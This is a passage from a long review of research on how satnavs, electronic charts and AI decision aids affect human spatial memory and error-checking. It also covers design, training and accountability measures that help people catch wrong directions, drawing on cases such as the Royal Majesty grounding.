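Drivers in a later experiment found their way better with the satnav but remembered less. In *GPS and Road Map Navigation* (Wessel, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues, 2010), 18 people each drove two six-mile routes in Charlotte, North Carolina, one with a satnav and one with road maps that had the route highlighted. They made more wrong turns with the maps, but their later sketches of the map route had an average of 28.8 correct turns, road segments and road names, compared with 22.4 for the satnav route. They recognised photographs of scenes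 equally well after both drives. With the road maps, the drivers who made the most mistakes drew the most accurate sketches, presumably because they had worked harder to find the way.

The map drivers had time to look at the map before setting off, while the satnav drivers had no time to review their route. An earlier simulator study by Burnett and Lee had a similar weakness. According to the review *Smartphones and Cognition*, half of the drivers in that study could look at a map for as long as they wished, but those who would hear spoken directions had only 20 seconds. The drivers given spoken directions remembered less of the area, which may be partly due to their shorter study time.

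Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, reduced the problem of novelty by testing young adults, nearly all of whom had used navigation on foot before. They also excluded turn-by-turn instructions. Twenty people in Kyoto walked one route of about a kilometre with Google Maps on a phone and another with a paper map. After each walk, they had to return to the start without help. Four people strayed from the route after using the phone and one after using the paper map. Participants also named more landmarks with the paper map, an average of four compared with three.

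This difference is small and comes from few people. The statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.047), and one of the four had also strayed with a paper map. The two maps also differed in scale. A hundred metres took up 5 centimetres on the paper map but little more than 1 centimetre on the phone unless the walker zoomed in. The more often people zoomed, the worse they did on the way back, but perhaps they zoomed because they were already confused.

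Before walking back, the participants were about equally confident whether they had used the phone map or the paper one. Sugimoto and colleagues suggest that phone users did not notice how much less they had learned. If so, phone users would have no reason to take a paper map next time. However, an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a real difference in confidence, and Sugimoto and colleagues call for replication.

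### Forty sailors

Müller-Plath ran one experiment at sea and two in a simulator, with 40 licensed sailors in all. At sea, 12 of them navigated legs of 7 to 19 nautical miles around the German island of Rügen, where none of them had been before. Each used a paper chart, pencil and bearing compass on one day and an electronic chart on a plotter or tablet on another. In harbour, they drew the area from memory. Four experts scored the drawings without knowing which method the sailor had used.

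| What the sailors drew | Average score after paper chart | Average score after electronic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Coastlines | 78 | 59 |
| Landmarks | 73 | 53 |
| Shallows and other dangers | 69 | 46 |
| Buoys and other navigation aids | 78 | 52 |
| Planned route and actual track | 70 | 68 |

The sailors remembered their own route about equally well after both methods, but they knew much less about the dangers and buoys around it after using the electronic chart. This could make checking harder, since a sailor who remembers only the line on the screen has little reason to question the next line if it crosses a shoal.

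The experimenters also tested situation awareness, the sailors' grasp of what was happening and what would come next. Twice on each leg, without warning, they called the navigators below deck and asked about the boat's position, speed and course, the wind, and the route ahead. The average score was 73.6 out of 100 with either kind of chart. When the sailors had to mark their position on a paper chart, they averaged 71 after using paper and 72 after using the display.

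The electronic navigators had a display that gave them the correct position, so the test could not show whether they had worked out their position from the surroundings or read it off the screen. If the display had been a mile out, they would probably have marked the chart a mile out too. The result therefore does not establish that electronic navigation does no harm to a sailor's ability to use a paper chart.

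The equal averages also hid differences between sailors. Those who had drawn courses or positions on paper charts during their last trip had better situation awareness with the electronic chart than with the paper one, and the reverse was true for the others. Müller-Plath concludes that only regular, active chart users benefited from the electronic display. This is plausible, because plotting by hand may teach a sailor to understand the figures on a screen.

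The evidence for this pattern is thin. Eight of the 12 participants used paper charts actively, so the other group had only four. The pattern also came from an exploratory search through many personal characteristics, and Müller-Plath called it preliminary. The second simulator experiment was meant to check it but did not show the same effect, though it was not a direct test because its sailors had no display while they steered.

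In the first simulator experiment, eight sailors averaged 98 for finding their way with an electronic chart and 81 with a paper one. The experimenters then took the chart away and moved the boat further along the route. The sailors averaged 73 after electronic navigation and 83 after paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of them got into serious difficulty only after using the electronic chart, and two others did better after the electronic chart than after the paper one.

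In the second simulator experiment, which separated planning from steering, Müller-Plath randomly assigned 20 sailors to plot three routes on either paper or a tablet, then had them steer from memory. Both groups started equally well. When they had to carry on from a point further along the route, the paper planners scored 89 and the tablet planners 66. The paper planners also knew more about where they were on the route and when to turn, although both groups drew similar maps of the area at the end. Plotting a course by hand seems to be able to give sailors useful knowledge before they leave harbour.

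### Drivers who take part in navigating

A driver can also engage actively with a route without a paper map. *Enhancing Environmental Engagement with Natural Language Interfaces for In-Vehicle Navigation Systems*, by Antrobus, Large and colleagues, describes four studies with a total of 61 drivers on real roads in Clifton, Nottingham. One group followed a satnav. The second took directions from a stranger who knew the routes, and the third from a friend, partner or colleague who had learned them from videos. The fourth talked to what they believed was an automated navigation system but was actually an actor speaking from a script. Everyone drove the same three routes twice, a week apart.

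Afterwards, the drivers were tested on recognising landmarks from photographs. Those with a familiar companion scored 0.85, those with the talking system 0.83, and those with the satnav 0.60. The drivers with a companion also made fewer errors than the satnav users when putting pictures of junctions in order. The satnav users drew an average of 4.2 landmarks on their sketch maps, compared with averages of 8.4 to 11.8 in the other groups.

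Antrobus and colleagues attribute the better results to drivers taking a more active part in navigation, but the directions differed too. The satnav gave distances and turns, whereas the stranger and the talking system named landmarks, such as a leisure centre just before a right turn. Drivers may have remembered landmarks just because they were mentioned. This can't be the whole explanation, because drivers with a companion often drew landmarks that had not come up in the directions. The studies had no paper-map group, so they don't show how a map would have compared.

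Taking an active part did not significantly increase workload, but with only 15 or 16 drivers in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate increase. Drivers using the talking system failed to respond to 25% to 30% of the signals from a device on their shoulder, while drivers with a human passenger failed to respond to 11% to 15%.

Drivers directed by a stranger questioned the directions less often than drivers directed by a companion. Antrobus and colleagues suggest that they trusted the stranger as an expert, or that people talk more freely with someone they know. How often drivers questioned directions is the closest measure of checking in these studies. But the researchers did not deliberately give wrong directions, so the drivers who asked fewer questions would not necessarily have missed more errors.

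### Does GPS make poor navigators, or do poor navigators use GPS?

When the same person uses both tools, or an experimenter assigns them at random, the results can't be due to poor navigators choosing the satnav. But such experiments cover only a few trips. Researchers have mostly studied long-term effects by comparing people who already use GPS a lot with people who use it less, and these groups may have differed from the start.

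In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later. According to *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), those who had used GPS more in the meantime now relied less on remembering where things were and more on fixed responses, such as turning left at a certain landmark.

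The order of events makes this stronger evidence than a single comparison. Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that heavy GPS use had caused the decline, and they found the effect even when people's ratings of their own navigation had not changed. However, people may not notice a decline, so some could have started using GPS more because their memory was already getting worse. With only 13 people, one or two unusual cases could also have a large effect on the result.

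Topete and colleagues surveyed 249 people, most of them students, and gave 61 of them a navigation test on a computer. These participants followed routes around a virtual campus, then pointed towards eight buildings and placed them on a map. People who said they depended more on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and reported use of turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not statistically significant.

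These results could mean that people lose a skill they don't practise, that people with a poor sense of direction depend more on GPS, or both. A person who gets lost easily might use GPS for every trip, get less practice and come to need it more. Topete and colleagues say their study cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also found that people reported using GPS less in familiar places and used it most for journey times and traffic, which a mental map doesn't supply.

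In a 2019 study, Ishikawa controlled for people's sense of direction and spatial ability, and those who had used car navigation more over the years still found their way less efficiently. This is some evidence that the link isn't entirely due to poor navigators choosing to use navigation systems more, but Topete and colleagues note that the navigation test had only three trials.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a wider review of the research, found that GPS use can weaken environmental knowledge and sense of direction but has only a limited effect on wayfinding. The reviewers rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. PsyPost described the associations as very weak, with frequent users only slightly worse than other people. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) reported on another study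 from the same year, which linked video games to better navigation but found no apparent effect of relying on GPS.

The short-term finding is better supported, because experiments on foot, on the road and at sea found effects in the same direction. But these experiments compared navigation methods that differ in several ways. A paper map is often larger, stays still and requires more planning, and any of these could help people learn. If planning matters most, a satnav user who studies the whole route before leaving might get much of the benefit.

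### From remembering a route to noticing an error

These experiments measured memory and orientation, not whether people detected wrong directions, so the link to error detection is an inference. To catch an error from memory, a driver must know enough to recognise the mistake, compare the direction with that knowledge, and act on the mismatch. The experiments are mainly relevant to the first step, whereas the students in the ambulance experiment may have had more trouble with the last.

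How often drivers compare a direction with their memory, and how often they act on a mismatch, could also affect how many errors they catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a satnav gives a wrong direction in an area that drivers have visited once before. Those who used a paper map on the first visit know enough to recognise the error 60% of the time, and those who followed a satnav 45% of the time. If both groups compare the direction with their memory half the time and act on four out of five mismatches, they catch 24% and 18% of the errors. A 15-point gap in knowledge becomes a 6-point gap in errors caught. If the satnav users compare only 30% of the time, they catch about 11%. None of these experiments measured how often people make the comparison.

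Poorer learning also matters more when a driver returns to an area or has to find the way back after the satnav fails. On a first visit, drivers don't have much of a mental map to begin with, whether or not they follow directions.

The experiments also covered areas that a person could walk, drive or sail through in a few hours at most. A passenger needs only a rough idea of the map of France to notice that a coach bound for the Alps is heading for Spain. People can learn the rough map at school or from a weather forecast, and these studies give no reason to think that following a satnav makes them forget it.

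## What design makes people compare?

Nobody on the Royal Majesty compared the positions from the GPS and Loran-C receivers. Each receiver produced a latitude and longitude, so a computer could have calculated the distance between the two positions every minute of the voyage. Designers can have a computer make the comparison, or they can make it easier for a person to do and harder to skip. Most of the evidence on how well these approaches work comes from simulators and laboratory tasks, some of which had nothing to do with navigation.

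### Alarms that compare two receivers

In its *Safety Recommendation* (April 1997) to STN Atlas, which made the ship's autopilot, the NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the receivers' outputs and sounded an alarm when they differed. It asked the company to build that comparison into its bridge systems and have them alert the crew whenever a receiver's accuracy or mode changed.

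A mode alert and a comparison alarm catch different failures. The mode alert needs no second source, and on the Royal Majesty it would have sounded when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, before the ship had drifted. But a receiver can only warn of a failure it detects. A spoofed receiver stays in its normal mode, so the crew needs a comparison with a second source.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the National Marine Electronics Association explains why the autopilot ignored the receiver's mark for invalid positions. The association publishes the standard that marine instruments use to exchange data, in which each message starts with a code for the type of instrument. A receiver that could switch between GPS and dead reckoning should have used the code for an integrated instrument and stated its mode, but the standard had no mode code for dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made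 the receiver, kept the GPS code and relied on the invalid-position mark instead.

STN Atlas expected an instrument with the GPS code to send only GPS positions, and assumed that a failed receiver would send blank fields or repeat the same position. But the dead-reckoning position kept changing as the ship moved. The NTSB said that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark anyway, and asked the association to add an explicit signal for dead reckoning. Later versions of the standard have one, the letter E (for "estimated") in the position message.

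The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the International Chamber of Shipping also advised shipowners that critical alarms should keep sounding until somebody silences them. It called for failure modes and effects analyses, in which engineers work out how the failure of each part would affect the rest of the system. Owners should repeat the analysis whenever they change a connected device. This advice is sensible because the receiver and the autopilot each worked as its maker intended, and the fault appeared only when somebody connected them.

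The International Maritime Organization's 2007 performance standards for integrated navigation systems call for an automatic comparison of data from at least two independent sources, if available. Ships often lack two independent sources of position. The United States switched off its Loran-C transmitters in 2010, and a spoofer can deceive both satellite receivers on a ship that carries two, as happened on the Maj. Richard Winters.

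### How large a difference should set off the alarm?

Two working receivers rarely agree exactly, so somebody has to choose a threshold for disagreement. As an invented example, suppose a computer compares a ship's GPS and Loran-C positions once an hour. When both receivers work, the positions are more than half a mile apart in 1 in 5 comparisons, more than a mile apart in 1 in 100, and more than 2 miles apart in 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the GPS fails unnoticed once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months of continuous sailing), and that the ship then drifts off its track by half a mile an hour.

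| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Alarms caused by a real failure | Time from failure to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 2,000 | 1 in 2,001 | About 1 hour |
| 1 mile | 100 | 1 in 101 | About 2 hours |
| 2 miles | 1 | 1 in 2 | About 4 hours |
| 10 miles | Almost none | Almost all | About 20 hours |

With the half-mile threshold, a false alarm would sound about every five hours. An officer who had silenced 300 alarms without finding anything wrong would probably silence the next one without looking at the Loran-C. With the 2-mile threshold, half the alarms would be real, so officers would have good reason to investigate each one.

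In the open ocean, even a loose threshold can be useful. An alarm set at 10 miles would have sounded on the Royal Majesty at about 9 a.m. on the second day, some 13 hours before the grounding. But a ship due to pass one mile from a reef could hit it before a 2-mile alarm sounded, so the threshold should be tighter near land. This need not cause many false alarms if the second source is also more accurate there, as Loran-C was when a ship came closer to the transmitters.

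Another method is to raise the alarm only after two large differences in a row, which delays it by only about an hour. If ordinary errors were independent from hour to hour, they would produce two successive differences of more than a mile in just one pair of comparisons out of 10,000. In practice an error in a radio signal may last all afternoon, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Making the check cheaper

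An alarm can only compare information that the equipment has. In a car, much of the independent information is what the driver knows or can see outside, so the driver has to do the comparing. Whether drivers do this depends partly on how much work it takes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to study whether explanations reduce overreliance, which they define as accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people overrelied just as much when the AI explained its answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task without help. To check an AI's answer about a written passage, for example, a person has to read the passage anyway.

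In their account, people weigh accepting the AI's answer, which takes no effort but is sometimes wrong, against engaging with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's solution. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging take much less effort. The rule for when a check is worth making uses the same factors, but the experiments varied the effort and the reward and measured what people did.

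Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to choose the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On 50 by 50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. In a second study, the AI wrote the path out in words ("left, left, up, right, down"). The words contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace the path step by step, and they overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation.

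A third study made the errors obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people. The design also could not work in most real systems, because software that can detect that its route crosses a wall should find another route. A satnav could still use colour to mark facts it does have, such as an unsurfaced stretch or a ferry crossing.

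In a fourth study, a larger bonus also reduced overreliance. Participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always leads to the right exit is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so it isn't surprising that some people didn't check at the lower rate.

These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding, but a satnav is wrong much less often than the maze AI, so each check is less useful and drivers may skip even an easy one. The participants had also seen the AI make mistakes during training, and they could look at the maze without having to steer a car.

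### A whole-route overview

Turn-by-turn directions resemble the written path more than the highlighted one. A driver can't tell from "In 300 metres, turn left" where the route is going, and a full list of 60 turns is hardly better unless the driver traces it on a map. An overview shows the whole route as a line, so the coach driver in Leuven could have seen at a glance that his route ended near Spain.

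An overview of the route makes it easier for drivers to check the instructions against an independent source they already have, their knowledge of where they want to go. The overview itself is not independent, because it comes from the same data as the instructions. Many apps show an overview before departure, but the driver can press the start button without looking at it. A design that follows the maze results would keep a small overview beside the next turn and enlarge it when the car stops or the software changes the route. This would not help when the data lacks a bridge's height, because a route under a bridge that is too low looks the same in the overview as a correct route.

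Another reason to show drivers more than the next instruction comes from *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a simulator study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a display of the aircraft's condition, nine had a display that showed them what to do, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the display that gave commands.

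A spoken "turn left" is a command, while a map showing the driver's position and route is closer to a display of the situation. A driver who gets only the command has less to compare with the view ahead. The result with pilots fits what happened with spoken directions at the A5 slip road, although the study had only nine pilots per group and was about ice on wings rather than navigation.

### Showing how confident the system is

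Checking every answer takes a lot of effort, so it would help if the system flagged the answers that most need checking. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a computer aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence level, which changed during the flight.

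The pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing a response is the closest of these to a cross-check, because the aircraft's behaviour was evidence about whether the aid had been right. Pilots who had seen that the aid's output was uncertain seem to have been readier to act on that evidence.

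The benefit of marking doubtful instructions depends on whether the marked ones are more likely to be wrong. For example, a satnav might give wrong instructions 1% of the time and mark 5% of all instructions as doubtful. If the marked instructions include half of the errors, one in ten of them is wrong, and a driver who checks only those can catch up to half of the errors with a twentieth of the work of checking every instruction. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the same checks catch only 5% of the errors, and the driver may trust the unmarked instructions too much.

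Phones already show uncertainty about position by drawing a circle around the dot that widens when reception is poor. This works for weak signals but not for good spoofing, which can produce a small circle in the wrong place. The GPS unit in Leuven could have shown no uncertainty about the coach's position or about any road to the wrong village. The useful warning would have been about the destination, since the unit's own list contained three places with that name.

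### Asking for the user's answer first

People who see a suggestion before they have thought about the question may never form an opinion to compare with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to prevent this. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They programmed a simulated AI to identify the right ingredient in 75% of cases.

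In one design, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these three designs with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI. The table shows the results for questions where the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

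| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs (57% right) and the ordinary ones (56%) did not differ significantly. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people with forcing designs also relied less on correct suggestions.

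Buçinca and colleagues did not find significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't establish that answering first works better than waiting. One of the ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this did not do significantly better than an explanation alone, which is a reason to be cautious about the icing result. The pilots, however, were trained professionals who could watch the aircraft respond, whereas the people looking at meals had few ways to check further when they saw a low confidence percentage.

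Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly, but not significantly, lower. People who liked and trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the interface its customers prefer could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

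The designs also take time and effort. A driver 200 metres from a junction cannot wait 30 seconds, and users who have to answer first must do part of the work they wanted to avoid. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance or reduce trust. Drivers who find a prompt annoying will turn it off if they can.

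A satnav could limit the annoyance by displaying a single question before departure, such as how far the driver expects to travel, and only for long trips or place names that occur more than once. Sabine Moreau would presumably have answered about 80 km, and the software could have compared that with its route, which was 18 times as long. The driver's own knowledge would then be the second source for a discrepancy alarm, which could ignore small differences because the worst mistakes are enormous.

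Asking about distance might not have helped the coach driver in Leuven, because both places called La Plagne are very roughly 1,000 km away. Asking about the region would have exposed the mistake if he had answered "the Alps". Neither question helps a delivery driver who knows only the address on the parcel.

### Leaving some of the work to the user

Designers can also give people more to do during the journey, to encourage them to pay attention to their surroundings. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) asked 64 people to walk an unfamiliar route of about 800 metres through Zurich with a map on a tablet. The map always showed the route, but the researchers varied two other features.

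For half of the participants, the tablet vibrated near three landmarks and displayed a description of each. The others had to choose three places themselves and type a note about them. The tablet also showed the walker's position either all the time or for 10 seconds when the walker pressed a button. This made four groups of 16. At the end of the route, the researchers asked everyone to imagine that they had lost their keys and the battery was dead, and to walk back the same way from memory.

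| Landmarks | Position on the map | People who took a wrong turn on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the walker | On request | 3 of 16 |
| Chosen by the walker | Always shown | 3 of 16 |
| Chosen by the system | Always shown | 6 of 16 |
| Chosen by the system | On request | 10 of 16 |

Nobody took a wrong turn on the way out, and the four groups did not differ significantly in how long the walk took, even though people had to stop to type their notes. So choosing landmarks seems to have helped them learn the route without slowing them down much. The instructions may explain part of this, because being told to choose places relevant to the route is a strong hint about what to look at.

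Hiding people's position did not help. The group with the most wrong turns had to press a button to see where they were, and the typical member pressed it 14 times, compared with 3 times among those who also had to write notes. Brügger and colleagues suggest that the button drew people's attention to the tablet. Removing a convenient feature may only lead people to spend more effort getting it back.

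The experiment measured how well people remembered a route, and the tablet never gave a wrong direction, so it is unclear whether people who write notes about landmarks are more likely to notice a bad instruction. Drivers also can't type at the wheel, though a voice system could ask them to look for the church before the turn. Such tasks can also become a routine in which nobody compares anything, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did.

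### Warnings, better data and help for visitors

The simplest design measure is a notice, shown whenever the device starts, telling the driver to obey road signs and use common sense. Lin and colleagues call such blanket warnings ineffective. Like an alarm with a threshold of zero, the notice appears whether the route is good or leads to the wrong country, so it gives the driver no reason to check one route more carefully than another.

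A warning about a particular danger is more useful than a general one. Lin and colleagues want route options such as "shortest" to come with a warning when the route crosses unsafe territory, as it did for the Canadian couple in Nevada. They also suggest an alert for places where two roads, or a road and a railway, run side by side. If the measured position stayed slightly off the road for a short time, the device would prompt the driver to look outside and confirm that the car is on a legal road. Even a specific warning doesn't stop everyone, as the No Entry signs at the A5 slip road showed.

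Other proposals would reduce the number of errors instead of helping drivers catch them. Lin and colleagues suggest that data companies should not add a road until they know at least its surface and clearance height. The software should also take into account the vehicle and the weather, so it doesn't send an ordinary car down a dirt road after 20 centimetres of rain. These measures would address the largest groups of incidents in their collection, and would work even if the driver checked nothing.

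Better data might make drivers check less, since they would meet fewer errors, but that would usually be an acceptable tradeoff. In another invented example, if wrong instructions fell from 10,000 to 5,000 per million and the share that drivers caught fell from 50% to 30%, unnoticed errors would still fall from 5,000 to 3,500 per million. This result would be less welcome if the remaining errors were the most dangerous ones.

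Lin and colleagues propose a separate mode for visitors because so many of the drivers in their collection were away from home. It would prefer main roads, avoid complicated junctions and block features such as restaurant searches until the car stops. Visitors need checks more than locals do because they can't rely on memory, but they also have less attention to spare. Any questions should therefore come before departure, when a visitor can still look at a paper map, and the drive should be as simple as possible.

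According to the SNSF, Johannes Schöning's research group suggests that apps show additional information about each route and let drivers decide. A lorry driver could then choose between ten extra minutes in traffic and a shortcut through a quiet residential area. The Canadian couple also had a choice, but no information about the road. A line saying that the last 30 km are unsurfaced, for example, could help a driver notice a bad route.

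### Links and maps in a chatbot's directions

Chatbots often give directions as text, sometimes with links to web pages. To check the directions against a linked page, the user has to open it, find the relevant passage and work out where it applies on the ground. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people will often skip this check because it can take almost as long as planning the route without the chatbot. In the maze experiment, the written paths didn't reduce overreliance even though they were on the screen.

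Users can open the link and still miss the error, as participants could in the life-support simulation even when they opened every reading. To find out whether links help, researchers would have to plant errors in the directions and count how many people reject them, because counting clicks would only show how many people opened the link.

A link is also a weaker check than it seems, because the chatbot may have taken its route from the linked page. Comparing the two can then reveal that the chatbot misread the page, for example by describing a climb as a walk, but not that the page is ten years out of date.

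The maze results suggest that a better design would draw the proposed route on a published hiking map with contour lines and marked trails. The Lithuanian hikers in the Tatras could then have seen whether the line left the marked trail without first looking up Niebieska Turnia in an index. The map must come from an agency or publisher that surveyed the ground, unlike the one the man at the Mount Shasta trailhead was carrying.

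## What training and procedures make people compare?

Shipping companies and drivers can change how often people compare sources, even though they can't redesign the receivers or phone apps they use. They can train people, make someone answerable for the check, or set a fixed routine. Psychologists have tested training and accountability in simulators. The routines that pilots and ships' officers follow come mostly from experience and past accidents.

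### Meeting a failure in training

Much of the evidence on training comes from the Berlin psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues, who used the simulated spacecraft life-support system. In an early experiment with 24 people, one group saw the diagnostic aid make mistakes during training, while the other was only told that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. According to the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues, about 21% of the participants, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and they had generally checked less than the rest. Five people are too few to show whether the training prevented the mistake.

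Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey got a clearer answer from a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*. They had 88 engineering students learn to diagnose faults without help and pass a test before they used the diagnostic aid. They told all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

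| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been if one person in each group had chosen differently. Surprisingly, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the mistake significantly more likely.

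In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap lasted the full two hours, although trust in the aid partly recovered. The students who had seen the failure did not spend significantly longer on their checks. Nobody retested the students after a month of faultless service, which would be closer to the situation of an officer whose GPS has worked for years.

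Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, so a trainer who only counted how often trainees opened the second source would have passed those five.

The kind of failure also matters. In another experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid's diagnoses were always right during training, but for one group it gave no alert for two of the ten faults. The other group was again only warned that failures could happen.

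The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of people who had only been warned about such failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them in training. The warned group learned roughly as much from that one failure as the others had from training, and 22% of them overlooked the second fault the aid missed.

But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, and those who had learned to watch for missing alarms were no better at questioning it. On earlier faults, the people who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

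If the same holds on a ship's bridge, blanking the GPS display in an exercise will prepare a cadet for jamming but not for spoofing. The instructor should also shift the displayed position by a mile without triggering an alarm, and time how long the cadet takes to notice. A driving instructor could similarly enter the wrong one of two towns that share a name.

### Telling people to check

A warning or an instruction is much cheaper than a simulator exercise. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared different instructions. The 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. The gauges were always accurate, but the aid gave each person or pair six wrong directions.

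| What the students heard in training | Average number of wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's directions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, with an explanation of how people over-rely on such aids and the errors that result | 2.59 |

With the explanation, people followed about a third fewer wrong directions than with the usual training. Telling them to verify without the explanation made no significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid (similar to the notice some satnavs show at start-up) made no significant difference either.

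The explanation may have worked because it described a mistake people could recognise in themselves. But the students who heard it followed more than two wrong directions out of six, even though they had correct gauges in front of them. None of the instructions reduced the number of events students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. It is right that they do not eliminate the bias, since some people made the error in every group large enough to judge. But training can still reduce it. In the experiment with 88 students, one early failure cut the number who followed bad advice from nine to two.

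### Making somebody answerable for the check

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors.

In Skitka's report to NASA, students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directions, with a correlation of 0.66. The students answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour after the fact rather than reporting what caused it.

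When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a simulator, it had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's request may add little. But when the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. This link may exist because careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

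Adding a second person to check did not help in Skitka's experiment, where pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. But the second student also had multiplication problems to do, to represent a co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to check.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that came closer to such a test. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner doing the same. Those who shared the job and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the responsibility.

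Loafing can cancel the benefit of a partner, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a person working alone finds 90% of failures. If two such people work independently and just as carefully, both miss a failure only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the pair finds 99%. If sharing the job makes each of them find a quarter fewer, each finds 67.5% and misses 32.5%. The pair then misses 32.5% × 32.5%, or about 11%, and finds 89%, slightly less than one person working alone.

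When participants working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

On a ship, this suggests giving each check to a named person. One officer could record a radar fix before looking at the GPS position, which a colleague has recorded separately. Their initials would show who had done each check. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, each officer assumed his colleagues were using other sources.

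### An oceanic flight, waypoint by waypoint

Officers on the Royal Majesty could satisfy their company's rule on regular positions by copying them from the GPS. A better rule specifies when to compare positions, what to compare them with, and how large a difference requires action. Pilots crossing the ocean have unusually detailed rules of this kind because they have no landmarks for much of the way, and controllers may have no radar to spot a mistake.

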